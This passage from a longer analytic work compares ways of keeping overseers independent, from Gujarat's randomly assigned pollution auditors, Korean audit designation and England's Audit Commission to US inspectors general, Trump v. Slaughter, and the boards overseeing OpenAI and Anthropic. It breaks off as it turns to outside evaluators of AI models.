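The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Testing each change separately would have meant splitting the 473 plants into groups that were too small.

The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. With back-checks alone, plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. And if an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditor still has a reason to make up the numbers. The flat fee also protects the plant, because an auditor it can't dismiss could otherwise demand a high price for a good report.

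The bonus offers some evidence on a single component because it began only in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading and divided by the pollutant's standard deviation. They averaged these gaps for water and for air, then took

accuracy score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2,

where zero is best. Auditors in the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, those in the next quarter 40,000 and those in the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because readings that are too high cancel out readings that are too low, the score penalises consistent bias more than carelessness.

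The pollution that assigned auditors reported fell during the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus therefore probably made reports more accurate, but this comparison is weaker than the main experiment because eligibility for the bonus was not randomly assigned. The number of audit firms working under the new system also rose that year, from 18 to 27.

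The bonus was also small compared with what a plant might pay to avoid closure. Moving from the top half to the bottom quarter cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350. One false report would barely change an average over several plants. Auditors may have worried more about losing future work or their licence. In the first year, they already reported more pollution than auditors hired by plants, even though the experiment specified no penalty for inaccuracy.

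The new system cost society about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative because they depend on rough estimates of the harm from pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, which may not have been long enough for plants and auditors to find ways around the new system, for example by bribing the engineers who did the back-checks.

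### What the state kept

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and didn't start the new system until 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the plant nor officials can steer the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price for the audit. 3ie found that the back-checks had still not begun in 2019. Officials instead reviewed the auditors' reports on paper, which would catch a missing number but not a plausible invented one.

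The state therefore adopted the parts that stop plants from choosing their auditors, without the part that revealed the false reports. Nobody has shown that this smaller package reduces false reports by 80%, as the full one did. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter from a 2022 report by India's national public auditor, gives some reason for doubt. It examined audit reports on 26 large industrial sites from 2017 to 2019 and found air readings that didn't match those from the regulator's own inspections. The chapter doesn't say how large the mismatches were or whether the auditors' figures were too low, and pollution can vary from day to day. But the reports weren't public, so outsiders couldn't check them.

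India has since begun to build a national system. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to let a company hire its own auditor. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out that they don't address the conflict of interest when a company pays its auditor, although they forbid other financial ties between the two. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to certify and monitor the auditors. In June the council's website still listed the application forms for auditors as coming soon.

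### South Korea assigns auditors for three years in nine

Financial audits are harder to reassign than pollution tests because an auditor may need a year or more to understand a company's accounts. But since 1991, South Korea's regulator has assigned new auditors to companies with particular problems. *New Auditors' Decisions for Released Firms from the Mandatory Auditor Designation Rule* (2013) describes this rule. After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding came to light in 2015, South Korea extended the practice to companies that had done nothing wrong.

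Under the new rule, a listed company may choose its own auditor for six years, and the regulator then designates one for the next three. The first designated auditors checked the accounts for 2020. *A Periodic Auditor Designation and the Role of Audit Committee* describes Korea as the first country to use such a system. The older rule for problem companies remains, and Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported that the two rules together covered about half of listed companies.

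Designation should improve audits in the other six years too. An auditor who overlooks a problem knows that a successor the company didn't choose will eventually go through the same accounts. The designated auditor has little reason to please the company, because the company can't hire that auditor for the year after the designation ends.

An earlier example gives a rough idea of the direct effect: the most lenient of nine auditors detected 54% of faults on average, against 70% for one picked at random. If the company chooses for six years and the regulator picks at random for three, average detection is

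(6 × 54% + 3 × 70%) / 9 ≈ 59%.

Designation therefore recovers about a third of what the company's choice had lost. Fear of the next auditor could raise the figure further. (The Korean regulator actually matches companies and accounting firms largely by size, which gives neither side a choice but isn't random.)

### Whether Korean audits got better

Several studies find an improvement. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designation went with better reporting on measures including earnings smoothing, in which a company shifts profits between years to make its results look steadier than they are. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, a Korean study that compares changes at designated companies with changes at others, also found a significant improvement in audit quality.

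The periodic rule makes these comparisons more convincing than studies of the 1991 rule, because a company's turn in a nine-year cycle has little to do with its honesty, while the problem companies covered by the 1991 rule probably differ from others in many ways. Earlier evidence on who should hire auditors was thin. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) cites little beyond a laboratory experiment by Mayhew and Pike, in which auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, hired them.

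But nobody can re-measure a company's profits with an instrument, so researchers have to infer audit quality from the accounts. Many use discretionary accruals, an estimate of how much of a company's profit comes from its managers' accounting judgements rather than from cash or routine adjustments. If these shrink under a designated auditor, the auditor may be stopping manipulation. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports another explanation from Korean companies, that designated auditors may accept only the most standard treatment, even where an alternative would describe the business better. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations using the statistics. Not every analysis of the first year found a significant improvement.

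Companies also complain about the price. The average listed company's audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Designation can't account for all of this, because the same reform set standard hours for audits and strengthened checks on companies' internal accounting controls, which would have raised fees even at companies that still chose their auditors. But designated auditors did charge more than chosen ones in 2020, and they worked longer hours.

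Some of the extra money may have paid for work that auditors had previously skipped, as in Gujarat. Some may also reflect bargaining power. A Korean company must hire the auditor the regulator names but still negotiates the fee, so the auditor can ask for more than it could in a competitive market. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the price in advance.

The evidence on lost expertise is less direct. Matching companies and auditors by size doesn't guarantee that a shipbuilder gets an auditor who understands ships, and a three-year term leaves little time to learn. The Korean study of designated companies found that audit quality improved further where a company's accounting-control staff were more skilled. This may be because a new auditor depends heavily on those staff to explain the business. Designation would then help well-run companies most, although badly run ones presumably need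 a good audit more.

Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* reported that by 2022 these complaints had led the government to review the system. The regulator kept the six-and-three-year cycle but cut back the 27 other grounds for assigning an auditor. In 2024 it announced that companies with especially good audit governance would get relief from periodic designation, and it later decided to let them postpone it for three years. This rewards companies for having strong audit committees, but the regulator now has to judge from the outside which committees are strong, and the evidence on co-opted directors suggests that formal independence can be a poor guide.

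### Compulsory rotation and who picks the successor

Other countries have tried to weaken the tie between auditor and client by limiting how long it can last. Under compulsory rotation, a company must change its accounting firm after a set number of years, but it still chooses the new one.

Italy introduced mandatory audit firm rotation for listed companies in 1975. A company could renew an audit firm's three-year term twice, and then had to replace the firm. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, used this rule to test whether the hope of renewal makes auditors lenient. Auditors in their first or second term could be renewed, but those in their third couldn't be reappointed right away. Companies' accounts were more conservative in the third term, as one would expect if auditors had been trying to keep the client before then. Auditors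 also know a client better after six years, which could explain part of the difference.

*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less, presumably to win the client. They later raised their fees by more than enough to make up for the discount. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. This could be because new auditors lack knowledge of the business, but it also fits the pressure to win renewal. Both studies suggest that frequent rotation could make audits worse if the client keeps control of renewals, because a larger share of audits would fall in an auditor's early years.

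A company that is forced to change auditors can still influence who audits it. Italian law made the dairy company Parmalat replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, and Parmalat chose Deloitte. Grant Thornton continued to audit some of its subsidiaries, including one in the Cayman Islands that claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that didn't exist. Parmalat collapsed in December 2003, when the bank denied holding the money. Rotation may have helped to expose the fraud after four years, since Deloitte had begun to question the company's accounts that autumn.

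In 2014, after the financial crisis, the European Union adopted rotation rules that normally require listed companies, banks and insurers to change accounting firms at least every ten years. The rules took effect in 2016. Member countries may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The European Commission had proposed six years in most cases. The company's audit committee must now recommend at least two candidates and say which it prefers, so managers can't present only their favourite. But every candidate still needs the company's approval.

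In the United States, three former heads of the SEC supported rotation when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as Duflo and colleagues note. Congress instead asked for a study, which the General Accounting Office published in 2003. The Office reported that most of the largest accounting firms expected the first year's audit to cost over 20% more. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and received hundreds of letters, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the proposal soon after the House vote.

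A calculation shows how little a long limit does about selection. Take the earlier example in which half of all auditors report 80% of faults, half report 20%, and dismissals after adverse reports lower average detection from 50% to 32%. Suppose the law now makes every auditor leave after T years at most. The average tenures become

strict: (1 − 0.2^T) / 0.8 and lenient: (1 − 0.8^T) / 0.2.

With a ten-year limit, lenient auditors last about 4.5 years instead of five, and detection rises only from 32% to 33%. A three-year limit raises detection to 40%, but requires many more changes of auditor. Assigning auditors at random and not letting clients dismiss them would bring detection back to 50%.

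Even these gains assume that clients can't recognise a lenient auditor in advance. A client who can recognise one will replace one lenient auditor with another as long as enough are available. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and its auditors still overstated the share of legal readings by 29 percentage points. Rotation does bring in someone who isn't defending their own past decisions, which would interrupt the gradual slide from small concessions to a cover-up that Moore and colleagues described.

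### England's public appointing body

England went further and had a permanent public body choose the auditors of its local councils. From 1974, councils could choose between the government's district auditors and an approved private firm. Parliament ended that choice and created the Audit Commission, which started work in 1983. The Commission picked each council's auditor, set the fees and reviewed the quality of the work. Its own staff did about 70% of the audits and private firms did the rest.

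Councils in this system paid for auditors they could neither choose nor dismiss. The most famous case was at Westminster City Council in London, where John Magill, an auditor from a private accounting firm, spent several years investigating the council's sale of homes in marginal wards. In 1996 he concluded that the council's leaders had unlawfully sold the homes to gain Conservative votes, and he held several people personally liable for over £30 million. The country's highest court upheld his main findings in 2001. If the council had been able to replace Magill, it would have had a strong reason to do so, but one case isn't enough to conclude that the Commission's auditors were generally stricter.

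In August 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Commission, which it considered expensive and too inclined to tell councils how to run themselves. The Commission transferred its audit staff to private firms in 2012 and closed in March 2015. Its work was then split among several organisations, none of which was responsible for the system as a whole. A new company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), managed the contracts, the National Audit Office wrote the rules for audits, and professional and regulatory bodies inspected the audits.

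English councils gained the right to appoint their own auditors for accounts from 2018–19 onwards, but about 98% asked PSAA to do it, so England is a poor test of what happens when the overseen party gets the choice back. It isn't quite a test of full independence either, since the councils' own national association had set up PSAA.

### Why councils' audits stopped arriving

The audits then began to run late. Auditors finished 87% of them on time for 2017–18, 57% for 2018–19, 9% for 2020–21 and 1% for 2022–23. By September 2023, more than 900 audits were overdue, and councils were setting budgets and borrowing money with unaudited accounts.

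Low fees are part of the explanation. The Commission cut its standard fees by about 40% when it moved the work to private firms, then by another 25% in its last round of contracts. PSAA cut them by a further 23% for 2018–19. Together these cuts turned a £100 fee into

£100 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.77 ≈ £35.

Not all of this was underpayment, since the Commission also gave up some work and overheads. But a 2020 government-commissioned review by Tony Redmond concluded that fees were at least 25% too low. In Gujarat, auditors who earned less than the cost of an audit seem to have invented readings. English auditors, who were inspected more strictly, delivered their audits late instead.

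Abolition probably contributed in other ways. It removed a public workforce that specialised in council accounts and could have taken over audits that private firms neglected. By 2018 PSAA depended on five firms, so it couldn't easily drop one that performed badly. When the delays began, no organisation had both the duty and the power to fix them.

Several other causes of late audits would have affected the Commission too. The government brought the deadline forward by two months for 2017–18, which made more audits late even if auditors worked at the same speed. Regulators demanded more work on the value of property and pensions after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. Councils had cut their own finance departments, so auditors often received poor accounts, and then the pandemic arrived. The Commission itself also made most of the fee cuts, although it did so while the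 government was closing it down.

Scotland and Wales kept public bodies that appoint councils' auditors. Both had audit delays in the same years, but far less severe ones than England. That suggests abolishing England's equivalent body made matters considerably worse, though Scotland and Wales have far fewer councils and differ from England in other ways. Abolition seems to have been one major cause among several, and it did harm mostly through lost capacity and coordination. There is little evidence that English councils used their new freedom to find lenient auditors.

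The government eventually dealt with the backlog by setting deadlines for councils to publish their accounts, whether or not an auditor had finished. For accounts up to 2022–23, the deadline was 13 December 2024. Auditors met it by issuing hundreds of disclaimers, which are statements that they couldn't reach an opinion. The disclaimers cleared the backlog, but the accounts went unchecked. This will affect audits for several years, because an auditor who can't trust last year's closing figures can't fully confirm this year's.

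PSAA has also had to pay more. When it awarded new contracts for audits from 2023–24, it told councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150%.

In December 2024 the government announced plans for a Local Audit Office, and in July 2025 it introduced a bill to create one. The office is to appoint auditors, manage their contracts, write the audit rules and oversee quality, which would bring most of the Commission's old duties back into one body. The government also wants the office to be able to run some audits with public staff, so that councils don't depend entirely on a few private firms. If the office both runs audits and oversees quality, it will have to judge its own work, and another body would need to back-check those audits.

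### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who verifies the audit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a flat rate | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings | Fee of 45,000 rupees, against about 24,000 under the old system |
| Korean designation | The company for six years, then the regulator for three | The company, at a negotiated fee | The next auditor, and the regulator's own reviews | Average fees more than doubled from 2017 to 2021, partly because of other reforms |
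| Compulsory rotation | The company | The company | The next auditor, and ordinary audit inspections | Extra work after each change; in Italy, a discount followed by higher fees |
| Audit Commission | The Commission | The council, at a set fee | The Commission's own reviews | Fees fell sharply as it closed and later had to rise |

An assigned auditor can be independent without being paid from a central pool. Councils paid their auditors directly, and plants in Gujarat do so today, but at prices they can't change. In Korea, companies can't refuse the assigned auditor, but they do negotiate the fee, which remains a weak point.

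An appointing body can easily see what an audit costs and whether it arrives on time, but not which errors the auditor missed. If its funders judge it on price, it will tend to buy cheap audits, and auditors will learn to please it by keeping costs down. Back-checks give it a better basis for choosing auditors. They were fairly cheap in Gujarat because an engineer could return to the same chimney and take another sample. Checking a financial audit properly can mean repeating much of the original work, so inspectors usually re-examine only parts of a few audits, and it may be years before anyone checks the work on which an auditor was lenient.

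## Dismissing the overseer, and rules that protect it

Choosing an overseer carefully does little good if the overseen party can dismiss that overseer. In the earlier auditor example, clients hired auditors at random, but dismissals alone still left mostly lenient ones. Factories in the Gujarat experiment could not dismiss their assigned auditors. Many other overseers have less protection, including the boards of AI companies and the officials who audit the US government.

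### Why the threat can be enough

Fear of dismissal can produce the incentive effect even if no dismissal ever happens. Suppose losing the job would cost an inspector $600,000 in future earnings, and the inspector thinks a damaging report would raise the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of publishing it is

0.1 × $600,000 = $60,000.

Some inspectors would accept that. Now suppose the head of the agency fires one inspector after a critical report, and the others put their own risk of being fired at 30%. Each inspector's expected cost rises to $180,000, and more of them have reason to soften their findings. If they all do, no more inspectors will be fired.

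This makes the threat hard to measure. A decade without dismissals could mean that overseers are secure or that they are afraid. It is much easier to find out whether a rule prevented a dismissal than whether it made overseers less afraid.

### Ways to protect an overseer's job

Fixed terms slow down the replacement of a group of overseers, especially if the terms are staggered so that they end in different years. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, so a president who can only fill expired seats gets

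7 × 4 / 14 = 2

of them in four years, and needs a second presidential term to appoint a majority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. There the same calculation gives almost three seats, which is a majority. Early departures speed this up in both cases.

A fixed term protects less if it is renewable, because the overseer has reason to please whoever decides on the renewal. For this reason, the comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), serves a single 15-year term.

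A for-cause rule allows dismissal only for specified faults, such as neglect of duty. Whoever dismisses the overseer has to name the fault, and the overseer can dispute it in court. A notice rule is weaker because it doesn't limit the power to dismiss. It only requires an explanation to a third party, who may object or investigate.

A separate budget stops the overseen party from cutting the funding of an overseer it can't dismiss. But an overseer with secure funding can still be dismissed by someone else. The PCAOB, which inspects US audit firms, has compulsory funding, and the firms can't dismiss its members. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss them at will, and the SEC removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021.

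Rules about who replaces a dismissed overseer reduce what the overseen party gains from the dismissal. In the auditor example, dismissing a strict auditor would achieve nothing if another strict auditor always took over. If the overseen party can choose the replacement, one dismissal removes a critic, brings in someone more lenient and warns everyone else.

### Inspectors general and the notice rule

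Inspectors general audit programmes and investigate fraud and waste inside US federal agencies. Congress created the present system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, because agencies' internal auditors had often answered to the people whose programmes they audited. The Congressional Research Service guide *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's approval. Agency heads appoint the rest, mostly at smaller bodies, so in those agencies the overseen party still chooses its overseer.

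Inspectors general have considerable protection while they hold the job. An agency head generally can't stop an audit, and must pass an inspector general's warning about a serious problem to Congress unaltered within seven days. At large agencies, the inspector general has a separate budget account. The president's budget must show how much the inspector general asked for, so Congress can see any cut.

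Inspectors general have much less protection against dismissal. The 1978 Act let the president remove one for any reason, but required the president to tell Congress the reason. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 then serving on his first day in office in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), concern in Congress eased after he renominated five of them. Representative L. H. Fountain, who chaired a hearing on the removals, thought the disruption did less damage than the impression that inspectors were political appointees who should expect to leave when the president did. For the next four decades, new presidents kept the inspectors they inherited, although no law required them to.

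In 2008 Congress required the president to give 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed removal only for cause, but the Senate dropped that clause because inspectors general disagreed about whether they wanted it, according to Lawfare's *How to Legally—and Illegally—Fire Inspectors General*.

The notice rule required little in practice. When Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of a national service agency, in 2009, he initially told Congress only that he had lost confidence in Walpin, and a federal court held that this was enough. Donald Trump gave a similar reason in 2020 for removing Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump also put Atkinson on leave immediately, which made the 30-day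 wait meaningless.

The Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022 addressed these weaknesses. The president must now give "detailed and case-specific reasons" and can put an inspector on leave during the notice period only in limited circumstances. Under the law, the inspector's deputy normally takes over, and the president can substitute only someone who already works in an inspector general's office. The acting successor must tell Congress within 15 days what work was under way.

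Joe Biden was the first president to use the new procedure. In 2024 he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general, and described a misconduct investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley still considered the explanation inadequate.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities" and took effect at once. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump that Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons that the law required. The White House called the dismissed inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025). The emails contained no evidence of this about any individual, although the 2022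 law was meant to secure such evidence.

Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. She reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not an irreparable harm, and that if she reinstated them, Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again after those 30 days. She postponed other questions, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case about the FTC. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that in July 2026 she was still arranging the next round of arguments.

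Under her reasoning, courts can do little to enforce the notice rule. The rule can still deter dismissals politically, but only if Congress objects strongly enough, for example by refusing to confirm a replacement. Goldsmith (2025), in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, doubted that Congress would. He noted that even Grassley, a longtime defender of inspectors general, said there might be good reasons for the firings.

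Goldsmith, a law professor and former Justice Department official, also thought the notice rule was probably unconstitutional. He expected the limits on acting successors to survive, because the president's power to make temporary appointments depends on Congress. He considered these limits more important in practice, since they make it harder to put a loyalist in charge immediately. But they apply only until the Senate confirms a permanent successor. Within months Trump had nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general.

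### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 Trump also fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued and lost. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that the for-cause rule was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency. Congress had since created many other agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

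The FTC mostly oversees companies, and it was the president, not a company, who fired Slaughter. But companies may now also be able to remove a commissioner by persuading the president to do it. Slaughter told the news site NOTUS that her dismissal threatened other agency leaders' ability to do their jobs freely (*Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*). Nobody has yet measured whether regulators have become more lenient as a result.

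The decision lets the president remove an FTC commissioner without cause before the seven-year term ends. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to fire for cause. It held that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The governors' staggered terms therefore still limit how fast a president can replace them.

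The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head or another senior official. Goldsmith thinks inspectors general are probably inferior officers. In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts also noted that not every office carries executive power, and cited an older case that distinguished suing on the government's behalf from investigating and informing. Inspectors general can't prosecute anyone or write regulations, so they could cite this passage in their favour. But they work inside the president's own departments and can issue subpoenas.

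At least two lower courts have since protected officials below the top level. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first ruling, which upheld limits on removing inferior officers. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had fired, citing only the president's constitutional authority and "the laws of the United States". According to *Judge* (Wagner, 2026), he rejected the argument that civil service protections usurp presidential power. Higher courts could still reverse either decision.

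### The case for letting a president dismiss overseers

Roberts's main argument is about democracy. Voters can dismiss a president but not an FTC commissioner, and they can fairly blame the president for a commissioner's decisions only if the president could have fired the commissioner. The FTC writes binding rules and can seek huge penalties. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Without the power to fire commissioners, a president elected to change the FTC's policies might have to wait years for their terms to end.

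He adds that an agency protected from the president still faces political pressure, because Congress controls its budget and legal powers. Commissioners who don't need to please the president may instead try to please the members of Congress who oversee them, in which case the for-cause rule mostly changed which politicians had influence.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two other justices joined, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that early American politicians disagreed about it. She also objected that the majority had not explained why the Federal Reserve should be different.

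Whatever the right reading of the Constitution, the democratic argument is stronger for officials who make policy or punish people than for someone who audits the president's own administration. Voters can't hold a president responsible for misconduct they never hear about, so letting the president fire an inspector general at will may make the president less accountable.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch, but only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that this removal power barred Congress from giving the comptroller general executive power. The GAO can investigate and publish, but it depends on others to act on most of what it finds.

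### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had about as much formal protection as a board can have. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors in the business had no vote on who served on the board.

The board had six members that November: the chief executive, Sam Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the public and the staff almost no details.

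Altman had recently tried to remove one of his overseers, Toner, who had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's views told *The New Yorker* that he had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to manipulate the board.

The directors' position collapsed within five days, under pressure from two groups with no formal say over the board:

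- More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Many had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some also trusted Altman or were angry that the board wouldn't explain itself.
- Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. On 20 November it announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered to take other staff too. This made the employees' threat much more credible.

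Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

Neither the staff nor Microsoft could legally dismiss a director. The directors gave up their seats because they might otherwise have kept control of a company with almost no employees. They had the legal power to fire the chief executive, but using it would have destroyed much of what they were supposed to oversee.

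This doesn't mean that the old board was right to dismiss Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary. It said that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The full report stayed private, and the firm's client was a board that existed because Altman had returned. Altman rejoined the board that month.

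### Who appoints OpenAI's directors now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation received about 26% of the Group's shares and special rights to appoint the Group's directors and replace them at any time. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors.

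On paper, a charity therefore chooses the board of the business. But when the new structure began, almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so replacing that board would have meant removing themselves from it. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, at least two of the Foundation's directors were to be off the Group's board within a year. One of them chairs the Foundation's safety committee, which can order the company not to release a model.

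The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them. OpenAI's staff can't pressure these officials by threatening to resign, as they pressured the board in 2023. But state officials know much less than a director about what happens inside the company, and voters or governors may want them to avoid a fight with a large employer.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

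Anthropic gives some of this power to an outside group. In September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. It appointed the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

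Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, which is short for people whose job is to be independent. A trustee who often disagrees with the others could be replaced when the term ends, although the trustees make that decision, not Anthropic's executives.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. It did not give the percentages in its announcement.

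Those percentages affect who can change the Trust. Suppose outside investors hold 60% of the votes, and founders and employees hold the other 40%. The investors can change the Trust alone if that takes 55% of the votes, but if it takes 75%, they also need more than a third of the founders' and employees' votes. Share ownership is also a poor guide to voting power. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights.

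Google and Amazon still have another kind of influence over Anthropic, which relies on them for computing power. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The directors the Trust appoints may be able to outvote the founders, but they could face the same pressures that defeated OpenAI's board if they dismissed a popular chief executive. Trustees who expect this might prefer directors who are unlikely to challenge the chief executive.

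A board could reduce these pressures by preparing for a dismissal. OpenAI's directors had no lasting replacement ready, had not secured Microsoft's support and did not publish their evidence. They might have kept more of the staff if they had taken all three steps, but preparing so openly would have given Altman time to organise against them.

### An overseer nobody can remove

Strong protection also keeps bad overseers in place. If a client has already picked the most lenient auditor it could find, a rule against dismissing that auditor only preserves the client's choice. Protecting board members from removal can likewise preserve the seats of a chief executive's allies. Protection makes most sense when someone other than the overseen party appoints the overseer.

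Even an independent overseer can be incompetent or abusive. In 2024 a committee of inspectors general found that Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security, had committed substantial misconduct. The committee can investigate inspectors general but can't dismiss them. Biden left Cuffari in office, and Trump kept him when he dismissed other inspectors general in January 2025. The long-standing reluctance to remove inspectors general may have protected Cuffari even though a president had good reason to remove him.

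Some inspectors are even harder to dismiss. Removing the Postal Service's inspector general requires a specific cause and the written agreement of at least seven of its nine governors, as well as three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission. Any three governors can therefore block it. The police board can remove the Capitol Police's inspector general only if every voting member agrees.

Anthropic's trustees could go wrong too, and since they elect one another, a bad majority could keep itself in power. The shareholders' override is then the main way to remove them. Raising the threshold for an override would protect the trustees from investors who dislike strict oversight, but would also make it harder to replace trustees who neglect their duties.

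Separating the finding of misconduct from the decision to dismiss could reduce this conflict. For example, Congress could let the president remove an inspector general only after the committee of their peers had found misconduct. A president could then no longer fire an effective inspector over "changing priorities", but could still remove a bad one. However, the peers might be too protective of their colleagues, and after *Slaughter* it is uncertain whether the courts would allow such a rule.

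## AI developers and the evaluators they hire

Outside evaluators test what an AI model can do, such as whether it could help an attacker break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users. Some also examine the developer's safety practices. Developers seldom need to dismiss an evaluator, because most evaluations last a few weeks or months and a developer that dislikes the result can invite someone else next time.

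Much of an evaluator's work requires confidential information from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually share this information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

### How developers arrange outside evaluation

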